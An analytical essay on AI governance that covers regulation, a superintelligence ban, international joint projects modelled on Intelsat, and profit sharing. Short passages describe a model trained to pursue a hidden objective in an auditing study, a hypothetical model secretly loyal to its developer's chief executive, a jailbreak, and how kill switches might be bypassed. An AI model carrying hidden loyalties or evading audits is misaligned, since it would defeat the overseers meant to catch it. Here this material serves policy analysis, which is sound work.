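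CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while those that mirror what the industry already does have become law. In 2024, for example, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Laws that copy the leaders' practices can still be useful, since they keep a leader from quietly abandoning a good practice and force large developers that lag behind to adopt it, but they don't give anyone outside a leading developer the power to stop that developer.

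Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump in September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also encourages steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so a signatory that dismissed its auditor would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure.

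### Banning superintelligence

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further. Sanders said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you hit the brakes". In September, he and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulations are in place.

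A great advantage of a ban on superintelligence over any policy that favours careful developers is that nobody has to decide which developers are careful. A ban would also deny superintelligence to the leader along with everyone else, so no American company could use it to escape outside checks. Amodei objects that authoritarian states might then build it first. A ban would delay Chinese laboratories somewhat, since they would have less to copy, but an American law can't stop a foreign developer that does its own research.

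Enforcing the ban would also require most of the oversight system that Amodei proposes. AI already outperforms people at some intellectual tasks and does worse at others, so an official would have to decide when the ban applied to a system, preferably before a company finished training it. That official would need tests, access to laboratories and the power to stop a training run. Regulation and a ban therefore differ mainly in how dangerous AI has to be before the official blocks it.

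### What a safety audit can miss

Most abuses of power would involve a model doing exactly what its developer wants, so an audit for accidents, which checks for behavior the developer doesn't want, could miss them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes a related criticism of rules like the EU's, which focus on how people deploy AI and do much less to address the power that builds up earlier, when companies design it.

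Anthropic's framework lists four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. To prevent overreach, it suggests letting the oversight agency act only on specific violations related to these dangers. If an auditor found that a model was secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive, the agency would probably have to show that this loyalty created one of the four dangers before it could block the model on those grounds.

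Auditors might not discover a model's hidden aim. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue one and challenged four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. The results are encouraging for auditors with deep access, but these teams knew there was something to find, and the people who had hidden it were cooperating with the test. A chief executive planning a coup would try to keep the incriminating data from auditors.

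Private internal use is a different problem, because the model might have nothing wrong with it. An executive could set 50,000 copies of an unreleased model to work on finding every official who might vote to regulate the company, and on what would persuade each of them to change sides. Much of this work may be legal, and a safety auditor could still certify the model, since it hasn't escaped and nobody has used it to build a weapon. Political use by customers raises the same problem. A governing party with sole access to the best model could use it to run its campaign, and a test for biological risks would not detect this.

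### Rules aimed at abuse

Rules against these dangers have to cover people as well as models. A developer could keep a log of who used its most capable models internally and for what, and store it where no executive can alter it. Embedded evaluators could then read a sample of the entries, focusing on large jobs and on anyone working with the safeguards off. The company could also require a second person to approve such jobs. In the imagined case above, 50,000 copies working on a list of officials would be hard to miss. But the log only helps if someone reads it. The evidence of Anthropic's accidental break-ins sat in the company's own records for about three months.

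A rule on equal access would stop a developer from keeping a much better model to itself for long. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing powerful AI with several independent groups, so that none of them can use it unopposed. Courts, legislators, rival companies and safety researchers are plausible candidates. Amodei's June essay applies a version of this to governments, in which anyone facing regulatory or legal action would have the right to AI at least as capable as whatever the government was using against them. If a tax authority used a frontier model to build its case, the taxpayer could use an equally good one to respond.

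Equal access conflicts with safety more directly than the other rules do. A model that can defend a court's computers can also attack a hospital's, and each additional user adds to the risk that the model will be stolen or leaked. The reasonable compromise is to give strong models to a few bodies that don't answer to one another, and weaker versions to everybody else.

*Whistleblower protection* matters because a secret loyalty or a private plot needs at least a few insiders, who could report it. Anthropic's framework would require anonymous reporting channels, ban retaliation, and forbid contracts that stop employees from going to the authorities. Protection matters more as AI replaces staff. In the earlier example, a plot with 100 people, each with a 2% chance of refusing or talking, had an 87% chance of including at least one who would. With ten people, the chance falls to 18%. If protection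 and a safe channel raised each person's chance to 10%, it would rise to 65%. The example uses invented numbers, but it suggests that protecting whistleblowers can make up for much of the loss of witnesses, as long as some humans are still involved in the work.

A developer can also publish the instructions its models follow. OpenAI and Anthropic already release long documents describing how their models should behave. If such a document says a model must not help anyone seize power illegally, outsiders can test whether the model refuses, and they can see if the developer deletes the line. The rule would need to cover versions that ordinary customers never see. Anthropic's document covers its general-access models, and the company says some specialised ones don't fully fit it. A secret loyalty would not appear in a published document, so publication is most useful against open changes of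 policy, such as giving a government a special version without the refusals.

### Could the rules protect the incumbents?

When Amodei called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted new accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in his company's dominance. The rules could have that effect whatever his motives. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on compliance, while one with $5 billion would spend only 0.4%.

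Size thresholds deal with part of this. Under the FRONTIER Act, only companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years would need licensed verifiers. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, accepts that this spares small start-ups but warns of a possible shortage of verifiers. If only three firms can do the work and each takes nine months, a rich company can wait, but a challenger may run out of money. The newsletter calls for published waiting times, written reasons for every refusal, and a right to take valid test results to a different verifier. The bill already requires a yearly government review of the market for verifiers. All of these measures would cost little, and none would make safety tests easier to pass.

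The thresholds would cover the companies most likely to concentrate power but exempt some of those most likely to be careless, a drawback their critics rarely mention. The safety case for keeping careful developers ahead rests on fear of laggards, and many laggards are small. A developer that earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules even if it trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capability might eventually make more sense. A lighter requirement for exempt developers, such as a single test before publishing the weights of a highly capable model, would fill part of the gap, but it wouldn't bind a foreign laboratory whose weights Americans can download.

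A weak regulator also benefits incumbents, because it has to rely on them to explain their own technology. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that an early version of the Obernolte–Trahan plan gave the overseeing office $300 million over three years. That is less than 0.5% of what Anthropic raised when it went public.

### Can anyone trust the overseer?

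An official who could halt the leading AI models would have enormous influence over the companies that own them. When Bullock criticised Anthropic's draft, he acknowledged that strong rulemaking and emergency shutdown powers are the easiest for a president who dislikes a particular company to abuse. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that Anthropic was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will.

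Anthropic has some reason to be wary of government oversight. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, publicly attacked one of the company's founders in October 2025. Early in 2026, the Defense Department insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it contained similar limits.

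Anthropic sued, and the courts provided a slow and incomplete check on the government. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

The government had a fair point that voters didn't choose Amodei and that it is odd for a supplier to decide how an army may use what it buys. But Anthropic's limits covered two of the abilities a would-be dictator would most want, and the government's punishment went well beyond buying from somebody else. If the same officials had also controlled the approval of new models, they could have held up the next Claude until Anthropic gave way. They could have done this without mentioning surveillance, since a regulator can nearly always find another test to ask for.

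The government had no safety law to use in June, so it halted Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through export controls. It cited a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Anthropic disputed how serious this was and argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases. The models went offline on 12 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the government was regulating carefully or continuing its feud with Anthropic, because no independent evaluator had published a finding they could check.

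These episodes weaken the argument that withholding blocking powers would restrain the government. It already has such powers under various export and procurement laws, which barely address AI safety and require little explanation from officials. A well-written statute could make the use of these powers more predictable. In its framework, Anthropic suggests holding all models of equal capability to the same standard, giving developers a fast appeal, and requiring the agency to go to court. In an emergency, the agency could issue temporary orders, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Under such rules, refusing to help with surveillance would not be grounds for a block, though the Pentagon could still have cancelled its contracts.

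It is difficult to protect companies from a vindictive president without shielding them from all oversight. Anthropic's draft favors companies too much, since the government could act only when a catastrophe is imminent and only after proving that nothing else would work. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps earlier. Starting with repairs seems better, because an agency that can demand a specific repair early is less likely to need a shutdown later, and a demand for a repair is of little use to someone who wants to ruin a company.

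Congress can also settle some questions by law instead of leaving them to developers and federal agencies. In his June essay, Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and closing the loophole that lets agencies buy Americans' data in bulk for analysis. If such laws had existed in February, his company and the Defense Department would have had less to argue about. He also writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

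An independent regulator would be safer than a department whose head serves the president, but American law makes one hard to create. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss the single director of the federal consumer finance agency at will, although Congress had tried to prevent it. Sending the same information to several places is a more reliable protection. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports, so a Commerce Department friendly with a company couldn't suppress a report on its own. But an attorney general who received an alarming report could do little with it if the same federal law had taken away the state's power to act.

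## Joint and public projects to build advanced AI

A joint project would let outsiders control an AI developer as its owners, whereas regulators have to control it from the outside. Supporters accept that only one organisation, or very few, should build the most advanced AI, but they want many governments or companies to share control. The project could then hold back careless developers without leaving its managers free to do as they like. Its success would depend on who votes, who can use the models, and what happens when a member cheats.

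### One laboratory for the world

The strictest proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give a single international body the exclusive right to train advanced AI. Countries that signed the treaty would ban everyone except this body from training models with more than a set amount of computing power, and would require cloud companies to refuse such jobs. Every country could join. The United States and China might champion the project, which could be based in a neutral country such as Singapore.

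Hausenloy and his co-authors proposed a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. MAGIC would start with models roughly as capable as GPT-4, look for equally capable designs that it could prove safe, and only then slowly make them more powerful. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for new discoveries. A company that cautious would soon fall behind, but MAGIC would have no legal competitors.

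Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on. Far fewer people would have access to the research itself. MAGIC's scientists would need security clearance, would face prison for leaking secrets, and couldn't work on similar projects after they left. A country that broke the rules, or refused to sign, would lose access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them.

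Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify how voting shares would be divided or how a member could leave. These gaps are serious because *Taking control* (2023) describes a second version of the plan in which MAGIC would also prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. MAGIC would then own the world's strongest AI and police everyone who might build a rival. The second version calls for democratic oversight, but nobody can judge how democratic it would be without knowing who votes.

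The plan would also be harder to carry out now than in 2023. Meta trained Llama 3 with about 40 times the proposed computing limit and published the weights, and banning training wouldn't take them out of circulation. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall as algorithms improve. If it fell far enough, governments would have to monitor university laboratories and small companies as well as a few giant data centres.

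### An American-led alliance

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a joint project between the United States and China neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of espionage would be too high. He proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European countries, and the companies might include Nvidia, TSMC, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would grow in five phases:

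1. The members agree on a pilot, commit money to it, and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a computing cluster and train a frontier model, testing it before, during and after training.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it with newer chips and more money. They decide every year or two whether to go on.
4. The project absorbs the remaining private and national projects. No law bans private frontier training, but chip makers sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps only to the project for a while.
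5. The project shares information with rivals such as China, and perhaps admits inspectors, to show that it isn't a threat. It doesn't invite them to join.

People in member countries could use the finished model over the internet. Alternatively, the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it.

Belfield thinks the US government would probably make decisions after consulting the allies, without giving them votes. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by financial contribution, but thinks each would risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. An ally that disagreed could complain or withdraw. If it withdrew, it would take its money, engineers and future chip supplies with it, but the computers would stay in the United States.

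Belfield compares the partnership to the programme that built the F-35 fighter, in which allies that paid more received more technology and earlier deliveries. The United States could also expel allies from that programme without facing the same risk itself. In 2019 it expelled Turkey, which had helped to pay for the F-35 and made parts for it, for buying a Russian air-defence system.

### How the United States gave up its majority in Intelsat

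Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network, is a more encouraging precedent. In 1960 the American telephone company AT&T announced plans for its own satellite system. The US government feared that AT&T's system would serve only rich countries, and wanted a global system that would win over developing countries during the Cold War. In 1962 Congress created a private company, Comsat, to build the global system with other nations. The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe this history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

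Intelsat began in August 1964 under an interim agreement. Votes depended on expected use, which the negotiators estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists the original shares. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and 15 other countries 18.4% together. MacAskill and Hadshar put the American share at 60.1%, but only 61% fits their claim that it could never fall below 50.5%. New members could take at most 17% of the total, which would leave the United States with 83% of its original 61%, or about 50.6%.

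The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote, but important decisions needed more support. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) lists 14 kinds of such decisions, including the choice of satellite, the budget and large contracts. The countries in favour had to hold a share of the votes at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which at first meant 73.5%. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so even with their support the United States needed some European votes.

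After 60 days without agreement, however, some of these decisions needed only 8.5 extra points, exactly what Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The Europeans could therefore delay the Americans for two months, but couldn't block them if those three countries agreed. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

European governments accepted these terms partly because they lacked the technology to build a rival system. They had considered threatening to build one, but negotiated as a bloc instead. The United States also needed them, because a global network required radio frequencies and ground stations abroad, and a system imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda. Members could use inventions from jointly funded work without paying royalties. When bids for a contract were equally good, Intelsat would try to spread the work among members in proportion to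 their shares.

The most important concession was a promise to renegotiate. The interim agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference soon afterwards. A member could also leave on three months' notice if it paid its share of existing commitments. A member that fell three months behind on its payments lost its rights, and the others could later treat it as having withdrawn.

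| Date | American share | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | 61% | Expected telephone traffic |
| Lowest possible under the interim agreement | 50.6% | New members could take up to 17% |
| From February 1973 | At most 40% | Cap in the permanent agreement |
| 1996 | 19% | Other countries' shares had grown |

The permanent agreement came into force on 12 February 1973. According to United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), it needed approval from two-thirds of the members, together holding at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held about half the shares, so the agreement, which ended US control, could not take effect without US consent. Comsat also stopped managing the system, after a transition that ended in 1979. In 1996 GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, reported that Comsat's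 19% was still the largest single share.

By then Intelsat's monopoly had ended too. President Reagan decided in 1984 that more competition would serve the national interest. According to a later GAO report, new satellite companies complained about Intelsat's advantages as an intergovernmental body. Intelsat became a private company in July 2001.

The United States kept its promise to share power, which is good evidence that a leading country sometimes will. But everyone had expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States had promised to give up power it was likely to lose anyway. A country whose AI was designing its own successors might expect its lead to grow, and would have much less reason to give up its majority.

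### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty based on this history. MacAskill, who wrote it, calls it unfinished and expects many of the details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy shares and join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the founders' list to make it easier for China to join.

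Members could train models using more than 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval, and only if inspectors could verify that the models couldn't automate much of AI research. The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI, and would pay for training runs three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Members would receive profits and could buy frontier chips.

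Countries outside the project that didn't train frontier models or attack members would be in *good standing*. They would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models, and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade, which could be most trade once AI does much of the world's work. The draft doesn't explain how a member could leave.

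The United States would own 52% of the project, the other founders would share 15%, and countries in good standing would have 10%. Countries and companies that joined later could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, including how the AI should behave and when to release it, would need a two-thirds majority.

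These shares protect the other members less than they seem to, because companies' shares would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States' 52% of the shares would give it 67.5% of the votes, just enough to make major decisions alone, unless the treaty counted the non-voting shares in the total. MacAskill's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, so any four of the nine could block one. The draft treaty leaves this condition out, and it should be the first thing that other governments ask to restore.

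Enforcement also counts as a major decision, so it would require a two-thirds majority. The others would own only 48%, too little to punish the United States, while the United States would need few allies to punish anyone else.

### A project that only trains the base model

A fourth proposal limits the project almost entirely to two tasks. A single organisation would do all the pretraining, which produces a general base model, and would test that model for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would adapt the organisation's models, build products with them, check those products for safety and compete for customers.

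Many countries divide their electricity industry in a similar way, so that the company that owns the power lines can't also sell electricity to households. An AI project with no customers of its own would find it harder to charge monopoly prices or build up large profits to spend on lobbying.

The proposal doesn't specify the owners, the votes or the penalties. Any of the three ownership plans above could supply them, but the project's internal work would still be a problem. The project could adapt its own models for AI research and so have private use of the systems most likely to help build their successors faster. A secret loyalty in the base model might also spread to every company's products. The companies could look for one if they received the full weights, but the weights could then be stolen from at least six more places.

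| Design | Who decides | What happens to other developers | Who could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | Members ban large training runs | Unclear |
| Allied partnership | The US government, after consulting allies | They lose access to the newest chips | The United States; allies can only withdraw |
| Intelsat for AGI | The US for most decisions, two-thirds for major ones | Members ban them above 10²⁷ operations | Other founders, if the kill switches work |
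| Pretraining project | Not specified | They adapt its models but can't pretrain their own | Whoever monitors it |

All four would hold back careless developers within their members' territory more than a voluntary agreement would. They differ much more in whether anyone could restrain the project itself.

### Limits on the strongest member

A government can break a treaty when it no longer needs the other signatories. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. British scientists then helped build it. In 1946 Congress, which didn't know about the agreement, banned sharing atomic secrets with any foreign country, and by 1948 Britain had given up its veto over the bomb's use.

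MacAskill tries to avoid this with physical limits. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine agreed.

These measures would make a seizure harder, but they have weaknesses. A government with soldiers at a data centre could try to disconnect the kill switch. Splitting the encrypted weights protects a stored copy, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and whoever controls that computer might then be able to copy it. If each founder could use a kill switch alone, one hostile or hacked government could halt the project, but if several had to agree, the United States would only need to persuade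 a few of them to hesitate.

A stronger version would build the limits into the chips. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic key, and others that would slow down or stop working without regular renewals. Since the countries likely to join such a project control the supply of the best chips, they could insist on these features. But engineers are still developing the features, which would have to withstand a government that owned the chips and could use AI to search them for flaws.

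Allies have the most influence at the beginning of a project. The United States depends on Dutch chip-making machines and Taiwanese factories, and MacAskill suggests that its allies could threaten to withhold supplies if it tried to build AGI alone. That threat would be much weaker once the project had enough chips, and weaker still if the project's AI helped the United States make its own chips. So allies should insist on working kill switches, shared keys and their own inspectors before they hand over chips or money, because they could do little to enforce a promise to add these protections after the first successful model.

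Timing also weakens the promise to renegotiate. Under MacAskill's draft, permanent arrangements must follow within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is earlier. Intelsat's members renegotiated in 1969, as the American advantage was fading. Five years after AGI, though, the country with the most control over it might be stronger than ever, and nothing in the draft would force that country to accept a worse deal.

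Even so, a project with eight other founders inside it would be harder to abuse than one without them. The draft gives members a say over the rules the AI follows, and suggests that those rules should prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Engineers from other countries could test whether it obeyed them. Anyone trying to secretly build in such a loyalty would have to get past people who work for different governments. Shared staff would help guard against secret plots even if the treaty couldn't stop the United States from openly taking over the project.

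### The entente strategy and its critics

The allied partnership would leave China out, and the Intelsat plan would admit it only on American terms. Both resemble the *entente strategy* that Amodei proposed in October 2024. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips from its adversaries. It would then use its military advantage as a threat and the benefits of AI as a reward, until its adversaries gave up competing.

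The physicist Max Tegmark calls a race to AGI a suicide race. He thinks nobody is close to being able to control such a system, so a democratic coalition that won the race would lose everything along with its rivals. He also thinks the United States and China could stop without signing an agreement, because neither government wants to lose power to an uncontrollable machine and each therefore has a selfish reason to forbid one at home. In his view, they haven't done so because their leaders still believe companies that promise to solve the control problem in time.

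Other people doubt that either government would stop without proof that the other had. Such proof would be harder to get for AI than for nuclear weapons. Suppose a government rates sole control of AGI at 10 points, the present situation at 6, a rival's control at 1 and a disaster at 0. It thinks that whoever builds AGI has a 30% chance of controlling it and will otherwise cause a disaster. If its rival has stopped, building AGI is worth 3 points and stopping is worth 6, so it stops. If its rival is still building, stopping is worth only 0.3 points, and racing is worth 1.65 if each side is equally likely to win. So even a government that expects AGI to end badly could keep racing until it can verify that its rival has stopped.

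Tegmark is right that fear could end the race, but a coalition that began by cutting off China's chips would make the checks needed to end it harder to arrange. If China clearly refused to slow down, however, the United States could only race or hope that China changed its mind, and Tegmark's argument is little help in choosing between the two.

Belfield thinks a coalition would alarm China less than an American project would. An American president could hardly plan a surprise attack if allied governments and companies had to know about it. The coalition's members would already be sharing training plans and risk assessments, and could give China redacted versions. This comparison is plausible, but China would still face a group of hostile countries trying to keep it permanently behind in a technology that might decide its survival. Belfield thinks a rival in that position would have to submit,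 negotiate, or threaten retaliation such as cyberattacks, blockades or strikes.

Intelsat provoked a much milder response. The Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small. That is weak evidence about AGI, because satellite telephone calls didn't threaten the Soviet state. America's allies reacted more strongly. When France and West Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellites, the United States agreed on condition that the satellites didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. That condition helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. Even friendly countries may start a rival project if the leader uses its control of a vital technology to keep them dependent.

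MAGIC would provoke China least, because China could be one of its leading members. But it would need more trust between the US and Chinese governments than any other plan. The Intelsat design at least offers China a share of the profits, but China would have to give up its own frontier AI in return for a promise about its sovereignty that it couldn't enforce.

### Slower than a company, and perhaps safer

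International projects have a mixed record on speed. Seven members, including the United States, China and the European Union, agreed in 2006 to build the experimental fusion reactor ITER. They hoped to switch it on in 2016, but in 2024 its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. The F-35 also ran late and over budget. Intelsat did better, launching its first satellite eight months after its founding agreement, though Comsat had ordered the satellite before the agreement. Intelsat aimed to cover the world in late 1967 but didn't do so until 1969.

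Intelsat was quick partly because a single company managed it and bought its technology from competing suppliers. MacAskill similarly proposes hiring existing AI companies. This should avoid much of the delay of building a new laboratory, but those companies would understand the models far better than the governments overseeing their work.

Slowness is a disadvantage only if other developers keep going, so it would not hurt MAGIC if its ban on them held. Belfield's partnership has no ban, and private companies would keep training frontier models until the fourth phase. The pilot and the next round could take two to four years. During that time, the partnership would add one more frontier developer without removing any, and today's leading companies might reach the most dangerous capabilities before it absorbed them. MacAskill's plan would instead bring AGI forward, because its training runs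 would be much larger. He accepts this in return for more control over when to stop, but the trade is worthwhile only if the project actually stops.

Joint projects have some safety advantages. They wouldn't need to release a model to please investors, and several governments would see the test results. They could also protect their weights better than companies can alone. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company could reliably stop criminal gangs or its own insiders from stealing its models. But strict security would slow research and deter some of the best researchers, who might have to work in windowless rooms and ask permission to travel. Secrecy would also leave fewer people able to notice mistakes.

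A project with more member countries has more people who could leak its secrets. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the atomic bomb project, was a British citizen, but several of the other spies were American, so excluding the British would not have kept the secret. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought it would be hard, if not impossible, for a multilateral project to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable.

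Nobody has run a joint project to build frontier AI, so there is no direct evidence that one would be more careful than the best company. A badly run project could be worse than a careful company, especially if it had a monopoly. MacAskill's draft allows the project to hire more than one company, and governments could require at least two. Each would then have the skill and access to check the other's models, while the project still decided how fast both could develop AI.

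## Sharing the profits, the access and the control

In a joint project, outsiders own part of the developer. A company that stays ahead on its own can instead promise to share what it gains. Such promises are much easier to arrange than a treaty, and the leading companies have already made several. How much these promises help depends on what the company shares.

### Money, access and decisions

A leading developer can share money by giving away profits or shares. It can share access by letting other people use its AI. It can share decisions, for example by letting someone else choose its directors or block a release.

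A company can share most of its profits and still control its AI. Suppose it earns $100 billion a year from the world's best AI and gives $90 billion of that to the American public, or about $265 per person. It still owns the model's weights and the data centres, decides what the model refuses to do and who gets the next version, and has $10 billion left, enough to pay for a lot of lobbying. The payments may even increase its power, because members of Congress who voted to shut it down would have to explain to voters why the payments had stopped. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on public services, more than 80% said no.

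Access is also a weak check on the leader if the leader can withdraw it. A company might let every hospital in Kenya use its model for free, then cut them off a year later. Its government can also cut off access, as customers of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discovered in June. A company can't take back weights it has published, but publishing them is riskier than hosting the model because it also gives them to competitors that are behind and to criminals.

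Only sharing decisions directly gives someone outside the company the power to stop it. Companies have been more generous with money.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known proposal for sharing the money. A company that signed the clause would promise to donate part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. It would sign before it had a serious prospect of earning such profits, while the promise's expected cost was still low. For a hypothetical company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, O'Keefe and his colleagues estimate that cost at about $650 million in today's terms, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash that year.

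The donation depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Inflation and ordinary economic growth therefore don't trigger it. The rates rise in brackets, like income tax rates. The table applies them to a profit of $5 trillion in a year when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Donation |
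|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would donate just under 10% of its profit and keep about $4.5 trillion. Divided among 10 billion people, the donation would come to about $49 each. Even a company whose profits equalled half of world output would donate only about 44% of them, and the rest would equal 28% of world output. The rates are preliminary, and a company could promise more. O'Keefe and colleagues kept the rates moderate partly so that signatories could compete with companies that hadn't signed.

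No frontier developer is known to have signed the clause, and it would cost Anthropic nothing today. World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so donations would begin at a yearly profit of about $120 billion. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

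Those results also show why profit is a poor measure of an AI company's power. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. A leader that spent all its income on the next model could pull far ahead without reporting a windfall, so it could avoid paying without the accounting tricks that O'Keefe and colleagues worry companies might use.

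They argue that the clause would be lawful because American courts let managers make donations that might benefit the company, and judge those donations by what managers knew at the time. They compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was small. He later made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax, but that didn't make the original grant excessive.

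A lawful promise isn't necessarily enforceable, though. Somebody needs the right to sue and to inspect the accounts, which a company could grant in a contract with a named charity but not in a press release. O'Keefe and colleagues leave the design of monitoring and enforcement to later work, and accept that the clause probably couldn't stop a company from deliberately breaking its word. A court might also struggle to enforce a judgment against a company whose AI ran the government's systems. It would be safer for the company to hand over shares to an independent body now, while courts can still protect that body's ownership.

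### Taxes, public funds and bargaining

Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but one company is easier to persuade than a political majority, and the clause could pay people in other countries. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, and reports a concern that taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories monopolise the profits. In June Amodei suggested funding a universal basic income with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also suggested universal capital accounts, which would give everyone some investments.

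Unlike a donation, a tax gives outsiders some control. A legislature can raise the rate without the company's agreement, and a tax authority can seize assets if the company doesn't pay. These powers work only while the state is stronger than the company.

A *public wealth fund* owns investments on behalf of citizens. Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed that large American companies give such a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. After ten years, the fund would own about 22% of each company. Companies would owe the shares even if they reported no profit, and the contributions would start before any company had won the AI race. If the shares carried votes, the public would also gain some influence over the companies' decisions.

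But the government would then lose money whenever a regulator stopped the leading company. A 22% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion is about $335 billion, so a pause that lowered the share price by a tenth would cost the public more than $33 billion. The regulator should therefore have no role in managing the fund and no duty to protect its value.

Anthropic announced its own fund in October. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that it would start with 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approved. That stake was worth about $75 billion at the valuation of the November listing. The board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by 50% above a baseline that Anthropic hadn't disclosed. If those rises compound, a tenfold increase in value could bring the fund's stake to 15%. The money could go to nonprofits, to workers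 affected by AI, or directly to particular groups. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that the fund, the co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, and a scheme that matches employees' donations would together commit roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares to public purposes.

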